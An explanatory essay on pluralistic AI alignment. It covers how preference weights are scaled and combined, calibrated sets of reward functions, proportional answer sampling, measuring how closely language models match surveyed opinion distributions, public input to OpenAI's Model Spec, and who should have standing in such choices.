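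Giving people equal weight means little until someone decides how to compare one person's utility with another's. Scaling each person's preference weights to sum to one is one such decision. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) instead scales each stakeholder's weights so that their squares sum to one, then averages them across stakeholders. It notes that the same averaging would work with weights that sum to one, but the two scalings can give opposite results.

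Suppose 70% of people weigh candour at 0.7 and caution at 0.3, while 30% care only about caution. Each person's weights sum to one, and the means are 0.49 for candour and 0.51 for caution, so the guarded answer narrowly beats the blunt one. If each person's squared weights must sum to one instead, the majority's weights become 0.92 and 0.39. The means are then 0.64 and 0.58, and the blunt answer wins. Each person would make the same choices under either scaling, so comparisons couldn't settle which is right. The second scaling gives more influence to people who care about several things.

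### Do comparisons single out the average?

Shirali and colleagues base their case for the average on their Proposition 3.1. They state there that alignment from comparisons is a well-defined problem only if the rule for combining people's scores is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. They conclude that this rules out the worst-off rule and the Nash rule, which multiplies people's scores together.

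The proof starts from the fact that adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its choices unchanged. Call the groups' scores for an answer r, the constants c (one for each group), and the rule that combines the scores f. If the constants are not to matter, the proof requires

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁)

for some function ψ, whatever the scores and constants. Setting c to −r₁ gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r), and substituting this back shows that ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ). If f is continuous or never falls when scores rise, ψ has to be a weighted sum.

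The first step requires a slightly stronger condition than necessary. To keep the ranking the same, the difference on the left only has to keep its sign. The exponential of a weighted sum would meet this weaker condition without being affine, but it ranks answers exactly as the weighted sum does, so the conclusion about rankings still holds.

In the summaries example, the worst-off rule can select a different length even when no group's choices change. Adding 4 to every score of the groups that want long and medium summaries leaves their choices the same, but the group that wants short summaries now has the lowest score, or ties for it, at every length. The rule therefore switches from medium to short. Short and long summaries still tie for the highest average.

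This is a real objection to applying the worst-off rule to scores that come only from comparisons. It doesn't show that the rule is incoherent, because other information might fix the zero points. For example, raters could say whether they prefer a given answer to none. Even then, someone would have to argue that an answer no better than none is equally bad for different people.

The problem remains even when the criteria are known. An answer that scores zero on every criterion is worth nothing to anyone, but the scales' zeros are arbitrary too. In the split population, the worst-off rule picks the middling answer about the business plan, which is worth 0.6 to everybody. Adding 1 to every answer's candour score would not change any rater's choices, but it would make the middling answer worth only 0.7 to people with w = 0.1 and the guarded answer worth 1 to everyone. The rule would then pick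 the guarded answer. The middling answer would still have the highest average value.

The proposition also assumes that the rule judges an answer only by people's scores for that answer. It may not hold for rules that compare answers with each other, and Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold for Borda count. Nor does it hold for a version of the worst-off rule that measures how far each group falls short of its own favourite and minimises the largest shortfall. Constants cancel out, and the rule picks medium, where the largest shortfall is 3 rather than 4.

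This version has its own weakness, because removing an option it didn't choose can change its choice. If long summaries became unavailable, the group that wanted them would fall short by only 1 with short summaries, while the group that wants short ones would still fall short by 3 with medium. The rule would then switch from medium to short.

Comparisons also do not fully support the average. Its units depend on the assumption that everyone makes errors at the same rate for a given difference in score, and anonymous comparisons may not reveal the average at all. The proposition also allows unequal weights. Medium summaries would win if the group that prefers them had more than twice the weight of each other group. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and they call the choice of rule a social and policy question rather than a purely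 technical one.

### Rules in between

A designer can compromise between the average and the worst-off group by maximising the average subject to a floor. If every group must score at least 0.5, the summariser does best by writing medium summaries half the time and dividing the rest between short and long, which gives an average of 1.17. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to turn limits like this into training objectives when the designer knows people's weights.

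Another family of rules, called p-means, raises every score to the power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values give more influence to people with low scores. Medium summaries score highest once p falls below about 0.79. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) proposes avoiding the choice of a single p by training a small portfolio of models that includes a nearly optimal one for each rule in a wide range. In this example, two models would be enough, one for short summaries and one for medium. Somebody must still pick which model to deploy, but they can compare the models' behaviour instead of debating the value of p.

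The people affected could also help choose the rule. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) studies how to divide goods among people who report both what they want and how much they dislike inequality. Taking their dislike of inequality into account reduces total welfare, as ordinarily measured, by an amount that grows at most in proportion to that dislike. This bound doesn't depend on the number of people, although one person's loss can grow with that number. The designer still has to choose a rule for combining the reports, and in this case adds them up.

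### A small set of reward functions

Instead of choosing one compromise, a developer could keep the disagreement inside the system. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions that vote on answers. Function j has a voting weight αⱼ, and the weights sum to one. The set's vote for answer A over answer B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if its votes match the population's pairwise shares. More exactly, it is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of

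(vote for A − share of people who prefer A)²

is at most ε across prompts and pairs of answers that the original model produces.

The set of reward functions can be small. Suppose a developer could draw k people at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward function. If a share p of the population prefers A to B, the share of functions that rank A above B estimates p as a poll of k people would, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). This bound holds for every pair, so it holds for the average over pairs, and at least one set of k people must do as well as the average set. Therefore, 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are always enough to keep the average squared error at or below ε.

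For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, regardless of the population's size. Halving the error takes 100 functions. The proof shows only that such a set exists. It doesn't give a practical way to find one, because nobody knows a rater's complete reward function. Even for a single prompt with known pairwise shares, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

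A calibrated set may not match the population's true distribution. Halpern and colleagues call that distribution "information-theoretically impossible" to recover from pairwise shares, and they aim for any set that fits the shares. In the summary example, suppose that nobody makes errors and that the group preferring medium is evenly divided over which other length comes last. The groups' own rankings are then perfectly calibrated. Another perfectly calibrated set puts medium first in two thirds of the weight and last in the rest, with each part evenly divided over whether short or long ranks higher. A system that followed a randomly drawn function from this second set would write medium summaries 67% of the time, twice as often as people rank them first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that fixing it would require richer data, such as people's favourites from larger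 sets of answers.

#### Removing outliers

A calibrated set might contain a function that almost everyone would disagree with. Halpern and colleagues score each function by how often it would disagree with a random rater about a random pair of answers. They call a function an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest possible score, plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. They prove that outliers account for at most 1/(β − 1) of the voting weight. Removing them raises the limit on the typical error from √ε to at most √ε + 1/(β − 1).

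This guarantee is weak where people disagree most. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of raters choose the more popular answer, so even the best single function disagrees with raters at least 37% of the time. Three times 37% is more than 100%, so no function could count as an outlier at β = 3. At β = 2 some functions could, but the theorem then puts no limit on their total weight. The score also measures unpopularity rather than harm, so using it to remove functions could exclude the views of a harmless minority.

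#### Training and tests

The training method adds one function at a time. The first learns from the observed shares rather than majority verdicts. Each later function learns from the remaining error, and the program then readjusts all the voting weights. If 60% of raters prefer A and the first function votes for A, the set overstates A's support by 40 points, which pushes the second function towards B. If the second function votes for B, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would match the raters exactly. The method needs several judgments per pair, but many developers record only the majority's choice, according to the later survey by Halpern and colleagues.

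The researchers trained eight functions on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Source of judgments | Pairs of answers | Judgments per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | Scoring models | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

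On prompts held back from training, sets of two to four functions had lower calibration error than any single function could achieve by casting all-or-nothing votes. The gains levelled off at around six functions.

That benchmark can be beaten without learning anything about which answers people prefer. Any function and its exact opposite, each given half the weight, always produce a 50% vote. Algebra shows that this pair still beats the best all-or-nothing function whenever the average majority is below 75%. Going by the table, it would do so on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The results on Reddit TL;DR are therefore the best evidence from human judgments that the method learns real patterns of disagreement.

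To check that the functions differed, Halpern and colleagues used each one to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were clearly different, though they were most similar on Reddit TL;DR. But a distinct function doesn't necessarily represent any person's views, because the later functions are trained on the earlier ones' errors. The researchers also ranked existing answers instead of training a chatbot on each function, so the test doesn't show how much the finished systems would vary.

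A developer could deploy the set of models by collecting an answer from each and either showing all the answers or merging them, by using the one model that best fits the user's request, or by drawing a model at random according to the voting weights.

### Answers in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues go straight from pairwise shares to the frequency of each answer, without building a set of reward functions. They want a rule with four properties:

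- **Monotonicity.** If people move an answer up their rankings, the system doesn't give it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one answer to another, the system gives the first at least as often as the second.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** An answer's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. If α is 1, the match is exact.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size. Only a group containing everybody can make its favourite certain.

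Ordinary reward training lacks the last two properties. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, training without a penalty for drift produces that answer every time. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, does the same. Giving a randomly chosen person's favourite answer has all four properties, but we can't tell from pairwise shares how many people like each answer best.

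Kim and colleagues therefore use the most that each first-choice share could be, which is the answer's smallest pairwise share. Calling this limit uᵢ, they give answer i with probability

πᵢ = uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ

In the summary example, the limits are 1/3 for short, 2/3 for medium and 1/3 for long. They add up to 4/3, so each is divided by 4/3, and the system writes short summaries 25% of the time, medium 50% and long 25%. This differs from the true distribution of first choices, in which each length has a third.

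Each answer's probability is at least its first-choice share divided by the sum of the limits. Short and long summaries are therefore guaranteed at least three quarters of their first-choice shares, and they get exactly three quarters. The designer can calculate this guaranteed fraction before deployment without knowing the true shares. With only two answers, the limits sum to one, so each answer's probability equals its first-choice share.

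The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. If ten answers tie in every comparison, the rule gives each one 10% of the time, so an answer that half the population ranked first would get only a fifth of its 50% share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no rule based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

A group that makes up a share w of the population can use manipulation to raise the probability of its favourite answer to at most u/(u + 1 − w), where u is that answer's limit. For example, if the group is a fifth of the population and u is 0.4, it can raise the probability to at most 33%.

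#### Paraphrases

This rule handles paraphrases badly, which is a problem because language models can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose half the people want answer A and half want B, so the system gives each 50% of the time. Now add nine paraphrases of A that people regard as equally good. Each version of A ties with B and with every other version, so all eleven answers have a limit of 0.5. The system would then give some version of A ten times out of eleven, even though people's preferences between A and B hadn't changed.

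In their later survey, Halpern and colleagues warn of the same danger for ordinary reward training, where the number of near-duplicates often depends on how a developer sampled the answers. Near-duplicates would probably distort a calibrated set of reward functions less, because functions that rank one version of A above B would tend to rank the other versions above B too. Grouping answers by meaning before counting them would also help.

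#### The trade-off with majority rule

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule even when there are only two answers. If 60% of people prefer A, majority rule always gives A, while a proportional rule gives B 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues let the designer choose a rule in between by making πᵢ proportional to uᵢ exp(βuᵢ). Setting β to zero gives the original rule. At β = 10, the summariser would write medium summaries about 97% of the time. As β grows, the probability of giving the answer with the highest uᵢ approaches 1, and that answer is the majority winner if there is one.

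They tested the method on 100,000 comparisons drawn from the same rankings of 20 films that they used to test the limits.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest share of its due that any film got |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule (β = 0) | 60% | 49% |
| Ordinary reward training | 78% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0% |

The limits for the films added up to about 3.8, which guaranteed only about 26%. The rule did considerably better than this worst case, but it greatly reduced how often people preferred its suggestion to a random one.

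Language models were harder because answers to an open-ended prompt don't come as a list. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a model to find, for each answer, the alternative that people would most often prefer to it, then used the results to train the chatbot. They began with Qwen2.5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and ten questions about people's favourite colour. The proportional version gave every colour at least 9% of its proportional share, compared with almost none under direct preference optimisation.

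In a second test, two simulated groups made up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups differed over whether answers should be friendly, the less well-served group got 50% of the share it was due, compared with 38% under direct preference optimisation. When they differed over how expert the answers should be, the figures were 14% and 13%. The formula is exact when there are only two kinds of answer, so the shortfall must come from training or measurement. Kim and colleagues say the language model they used to classify the answers added noise.

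### When should a system sample its answers?

Sampling suits tasks where variety is valuable and no single answer has to be right. Halpern and colleagues suggest using it for image generation, storytelling and recommendations, where ordinary training tends to make a model repeat a few popular outputs. If thousands of people ask for a story, a mix of stories that reflects their tastes is better than thousands of similar ones.

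Following a randomly chosen person's preferences also gives people little reason to misreport their own. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method is strategyproof, since a person's report matters only if the system picks them, and then lying can only hurt them. A developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each person, because one model can produce the same expected impact.

Sampling can still serve individual users badly, as it did in the split population. If the summariser samples a length for each request, its summaries will vary unpredictably. If it samples once per user, two thirds of users will always get a length they didn't want. Asking users which length they want would be better in both cases, so sampling makes most sense when the system can't ask or when many people see its outputs together.

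A system that samples answers in proportion to people's preferences will sometimes repeat common mistakes about facts. If 30% of people preferred an answer saying that antibiotics cure flu, the system would give that answer 30% of the time. Choosing the most popular answer would avoid that mistake but would repeat any misconception that most people shared. The system should take its facts from evidence and use preferences to decide matters such as length, tone and level of detail.

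On safety questions, users may also get a rare but dangerous answer by asking repeatedly. Suppose 1% of people favour giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. A system that sampled answers in proportion to their support would give the instructions about 10,000 times in a million requests, and someone who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting them at least once. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better than personalisation where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes. For highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal, though they warn that neutral wording can hide a bias and that frequent refusals make a system less useful.

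A developer can combine these approaches by first excluding unacceptable answers and then sampling from the rest. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting what the developer excluded, who made that decision, and whether the exclusions suppress some populations' views more than others'.

If the developer excludes an answer, they also need to know more than people's first choices. Suppose 50% of people favour answer A, 30% favour B and 20% favour C, and the developer excludes C. If the developer rescales the remaining shares, the system gives A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. But if everyone who favoured C has B as their second choice, the population is now evenly divided between A and B. First-choice shares don't show how C's supporters would choose between A and B, so the developer would need to ask people to choose between the two, or know more of their rankings.

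## How well have language models matched a population?

Researchers have brought language models closer to measured distributions of opinion, but large errors remain, and most tests use multiple-choice survey questions rather than ordinary conversations.

### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure of a mismatch is total variation distance. For each answer y, take the difference between the population's share, P(y), and the model's, Q(y). Then add up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

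TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, while a model gives those answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the total variation distance is half their sum, or 0.2. This means a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents'. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. When there are only two possible answers, it equals the model's error in the share giving either answer.

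This measure gives all wrong answers equal weight. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far along a scale the answers would have to move, so mistaking "a top priority" for "an important priority" adds less distance than mistaking it for "should not be done". Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is harder to interpret. A value of 0.27 is roughly the distance between a 50–50 split and an 80–20 or 85–15 split, depending on the base of the logarithm.

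### Training on survey answers

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on political questions from Pew surveys. The training pushed the model's probability for each option towards the share of respondents who chose it. Jo used 70% of the 1,506 questions for training, 15% to choose settings and 15% for testing.

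| Model | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| Original, one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Original, best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained, on its training questions | 0.12 |
| Trained, on new questions | 0.13 |

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's answers more or less varied without changing which one is most likely. Adjusting it once produced more than half the improvement that training did on new questions, without teaching the model anything about particular opinions. Choosing the best temperature for each question did better still, but requires already knowing the correct distribution.

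The trained model did almost as well on new questions as on those it had seen in training. But both groups came from the same collection, and a random split can put closely related questions in both groups.

Jo also trained models on one topic at a time, using eight topics such as religion, gender and COVID-19, and tested each model on the other topics. The trained model did better than the original for nearly every pair of training and test topics. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions, after training on politics or COVID-19. Jo's explanation is that opinions on these topics are related. But a model might also have improved on every topic just by learning to vary its answers more. Comparing the trained models with the original at an adjusted temperature would have helped to separate the two explanations.

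Questions without a list of options were much harder. Jo used data from the game show *Family Feud*, in which a panel of 100 people answers questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Jo generated 100 answers to each question with the model and grouped those with similar meanings. Training on a tenth of the data reduced the average total variation distance on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67, so about two thirds of the model's answers would still have had to change to match the panel's distribution. After training, none of the model's answers matched any of the panel's on about 20% of new questions, down from 30%.

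### Building a population from its parts

Many populations have a census but no survey on the question a developer cares about. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to estimate opinions from the population's composition alone. For each question and country, their method works as follows:

1. A language model picks relevant characteristics, such as religion or education, to add to age and gender. The program combines them into groups and removes implausible combinations.
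2. A model writes a persona for each group and several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
3. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective. The program averages these within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested this on international survey questions. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance for 1,191 questions, covering 131 countries, that were not used to train any of the methods.

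| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Averaging models of different communities | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Training on other questions' survey results | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism had the lowest error with three of the four models, but the lowest error in the table, 0.217, came from training on real opinions. With Qwen2.5, the same training produced much higher error than just naming the country, so the training's failures may reflect its procedure more than the value of opinion data.

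Qwen2.5's error on the countries with respondent-level data rose from 0.211 to 0.314 when it generated only one perspective per group instead of several. Generating varied perspectives without demographic groups also usually did worse than the full method, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains.

More surprisingly, giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population. On the full set of questions, Qwen2.5's error was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights. If the group estimates and group sizes had both been right, population weights would have reproduced the country's distribution exactly.

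Wu and colleagues found that estimates tended to be less accurate for groups with larger weights. The weights were also approximate, because the method multiplies separate population figures as if the characteristics were unrelated. If 30% of a country is over 60 and 40% is religious, the method estimates that 12% is both, even if older people there are more likely to be religious. Equal weighting therefore seems to work by reducing the effect of poor estimates, and it might do worse if those estimates improved.

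### Simulated respondents

A researcher can also simulate a survey one person at a time, by giving a model a real respondent's profile and asking how that person would answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) finds that predicting more individuals correctly can produce a less accurate overall distribution.

Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question, and their profiles don't help predict which people do. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone gets 60% of individuals right, but its distribution is 100% "yes", a total variation distance of 0.4 from the true distribution. A model that predicts "yes" for a random 60% of people matches the distribution but gets 52% of individuals right on average (0.6² + 0.4²). A prompt that asks for the most likely answer for each profile can therefore improve individual accuracy while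 making the predicted distribution less accurate.

Repeating the simulation doesn't reveal this problem, because a simulated respondent can give the same wrong answer every time. Over ten runs with the same profiles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent, scoring 0.60 on one survey item and 0.77 on another.

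The result also depends on how the researcher obtains the model's answers. The researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, generate many replies and count them, or ask the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods measure different quantities, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) finds that the method affects how well simulated answers fit both individuals and subpopulations.

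### Predicting how raters will divide

Li and colleagues trained models to predict pairwise shares, for use as automated judges of other models' answers. Their most successful method rewards a prediction by

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the second answer, and y is 1 if the rater did and 0 otherwise. If 70% of raters prefer the second answer, predicting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while predicting 1 earns only 0.70. Predicting the true share earns the most, so this method can learn from a single judgment per question.

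The table gives the typical error on 1,000 test questions, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a probability | 35 | 43 |
| Adjusting the temperature | 29 | 34 |
| Training with this reward | 28 | 30 |

For Gemma, training barely beat the temperature adjustment. Each target came from only ten votes, but the resulting noise can account for at most about a third of Gemma's remaining squared error.

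Li and colleagues also measured calibration. A judge is calibrated if, for example, raters choose an answer 70% of the time when the judge predicts a 70% chance that they will. On this measure, the temperature adjustment did slightly better for Gemma, with an error of 0.083 compared with 0.088. Calibration alone is a weak test, because if the second answer wins half of all comparisons, a judge that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated even though its predictions give no information about which comparisons the second answer is more likely to win.

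Training did make the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, Qwen2.5's verdict stayed the same 90% of the time after training, up from 50%.

The votes came from personas played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these errors measure distance from a simulated population. The one test on human judgments used the majority verdict of three experts. Gemma matched it 73% of the time and GPT-4 66%, but these figures don't show whether the predicted shares were right.

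### When errors cancel

In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that reverses two equal groups' preferences, the errors cancel completely:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's share for A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Measuring the distance separately for each group would catch this. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting each group's result, size and uncertainty alongside the total, and looking at the worst-served group as well as the average. If the group sizes are correct, the overall distance cannot exceed the weighted average of the groups' distances, so good results for every group guarantee a good total, but the total can be good even when some groups' results are poor.

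Wu, Chen and colleagues ran such a check by reconstructing groups' answers from individual survey records, which were available for 79% of their groups. Qwen2.5's average error was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries. Sampling error in small groups probably explains some of the difference. Generating several perspectives reduced the group error by 30% and the country error by 33%, so the improvement for countries did not come only from errors cancelling out.

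Another check is to look for answers the model never gives. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group chooses three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model has left out the view of one person in ten. A researcher should also compare the differences between groups, since a model can be fairly close to each group while making the groups look too similar or too different.

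Errors can still cancel within the smallest group the researcher examines. These checks also don't show whether the model gives the same combinations of answers to different questions as people do, which matters for simulated respondents because each answers many questions.

### From survey answers to conversations

Jo's experiments give reason to doubt that training a model to match survey answers changes how it behaves in conversation. After training the model on the Pew questions, Jo generated 100 free-form replies to each of eight prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Training had changed the probabilities of answer letters such as A and B, but the replies were not discernibly different from the original model's.

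It also made the model less accurate in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo charted from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training on *Family Feud* improved those scores, but the model then cut off about a third of its short stories early and often told jokes without punchlines. Jo suggests that training on very short answers taught it to stop too soon.

These results come from one very small model, and larger models may carry more over from surveys to conversation. A developer would have to test that directly. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes one approach, in which a model writes 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a question, starting with those that best reflect its preferences. The researcher can then compare the values in these arguments with those in the model's short answers.

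Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching how often people give an answer doesn't show that a model has captured why they give it. This matters more for a chatbot than for a forecast, because users see the chatbot's explanation as well as its conclusion.

### When the users are different

If users and raters have different preferences, a model that matches its raters perfectly will miss the users' distribution by the distance between the two groups' distributions.

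Changes in who uses a system can also expose errors that used to cancel. Suppose the model that reversed the two groups' preferences goes into use, and Group 1 grows to 70% of users. The share of users who prefer A is now

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

If the model still treats each group as before, it gives A only 38% of the time. The total variation distance has risen from 0 to 0.24, although neither the model nor anyone's preferences have changed. If the model had been right about each group, its answers would have shifted with the population's. A model that gave everyone A half the time would be off by 12 points.

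This is a practical reason to test a model on each group separately before release. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing on later periods, unfamiliar groups and new combinations of characteristics, since a model that does well on new questions may still do poorly on any of these.

### When preferences change after release

People's preferences can change too, and the system may affect how they change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this for personal assistants. A user's values, V, move towards the values best suited to current social conditions, E. The assistant keeps its own estimate of the user's values, M, which lags behind and pulls the user back towards it. Leaving out social influence and random changes, the equations are

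M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)
V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, α is how strongly it influences the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. If conditions change by a steady amount v at each step, the user eventually trails them by

v(1 + α/λ)/w

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the user's values trail conditions by 0.1 if no assistant influences them. With α = 0.2, the gap is 0.5 if the assistant updates slowly (λ = 0.05) but only 0.14 if it updates quickly (λ = 0.5). If the assistant never updates, the user's values eventually change only a third as fast as conditions do, and the gap keeps growing. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in.

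Users might not notice, because the model assumes they trust an assistant whose estimate is close to their current values. They may keep relying on it while both fall behind.

The model is meant for exploring possibilities, not forecasting. It assumes that each set of conditions has a set of values best suited to it, which many people would dispute, and its conclusions depend on how strongly assistants influence their users. But it suggests a danger in estimating a population's preferences once and training every later language model to match them.

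Repeating the survey would help, though the new answers might partly reflect the system's own influence. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. To separate such influence from other changes, a developer could survey similar people who don't use the system, or delay access for randomly chosen users.

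### What developers have done with public input

Developers have mostly looked for shared preferences instead of trying to match a distribution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic chose a target population, collected principles from the public and trained a model on them. Agreed principles can be useful, but they don't show how people were divided.

OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) and gave a fuller account in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). Over 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English.

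Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

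The 80% figure is consistent with very different distributions of opinion. Everyone could have agreed with the Spec on four fifths of the choices, or a fifth of the participants could have disagreed with it on all of them. One revision might satisfy everybody in the first case, but no single default would in the second. OpenAI published the data, and researchers could distinguish these cases if the data show which rankings came from the same person.

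OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. Researchers and AI models turned the participants' rankings and explanations into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

One adopted change clarified the Spec's written rules on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, the Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording allowed content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party, with the same limit. OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how the change affected a deployed model's answers.

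OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted to allow more tailored political content, but the company was concerned about targeting individuals on a large scale. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out. A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed while it worked on safeguards.

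In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that the company was still investing in collective alignment. The Spec has changed since the participants' rankings were compared with it, so the 80% agreement describes an older version. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective, which would require estimating how people's preferences differ as well as what they share.

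## Why should a population's preferences count as a moral target?

OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec and then declined two changes that many participants wanted. Whether that was wrong depends on how much authority people's preferences should have over an AI system. The case for giving them a great deal of authority goes roughly like this:

- A system that serves many people should answer to them.
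- Their preferences are evidence of what serves or respects them.
- An accurate estimate of the preference distribution represents those preferences fairly.
- Developers should therefore derive the system's behaviour from that distribution.

Few researchers state the argument this plainly, but much of the work on pluralistic alignment seems to rely on something like it. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a fair picture of what people want doesn't settle what a system ought to do. The premises also have problems.

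### Who should the system answer to?

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of such a system into three choices: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers have to make these choices at the start, because a vote cannot decide who may take part in it. Baum points out that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

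Sampling methods can show whether raters resemble a target population, but not who belongs in that population. Baum considers a self-driving car that can travel fast, which suits its passengers, or slowly, which uses less energy and pollutes less. Suppose 80% of passengers want to go fast, but only 10% of the people who breathe the fumes do, and there are three such people for every passenger. If only passengers have standing, support for speed is 80%. If everyone has standing, it is

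0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%

Both figures are accurate, so better data wouldn't help a designer choose between them.

Chatbots also affect people who don't use them. If a manager asks a chatbot for help writing an employee's reference, the employee has an interest in how candid the reference is, but has no say if only users' preferences count. Counting all citizens' preferences would include many affected non-users, but it would leave out people in other countries and, if it followed voting rules, children. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15.

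Future people can't answer surveys, and they could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Giving them standing means appointing someone to speak for them. Animals need a proxy as well. Researchers can observe their behaviour or scan their brains, but must make sweeping assumptions to infer the animals' views from the results. Baum worries that robots running factory farms could treat livestock even worse than people do now if they learned their values only from humans. Raters who care about animals might prevent this, but the animals' suffering would then count only as much as the raters cared about it.

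A target based on a population's preferences also gives people who want to influence it a reason to change who is in the population. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that manipulators could resort to fertility policy or even genocide. These examples are extreme, but a purely descriptive target would provide no grounds for objecting to them afterwards, because the survivors' preferences would then be the population's preferences.

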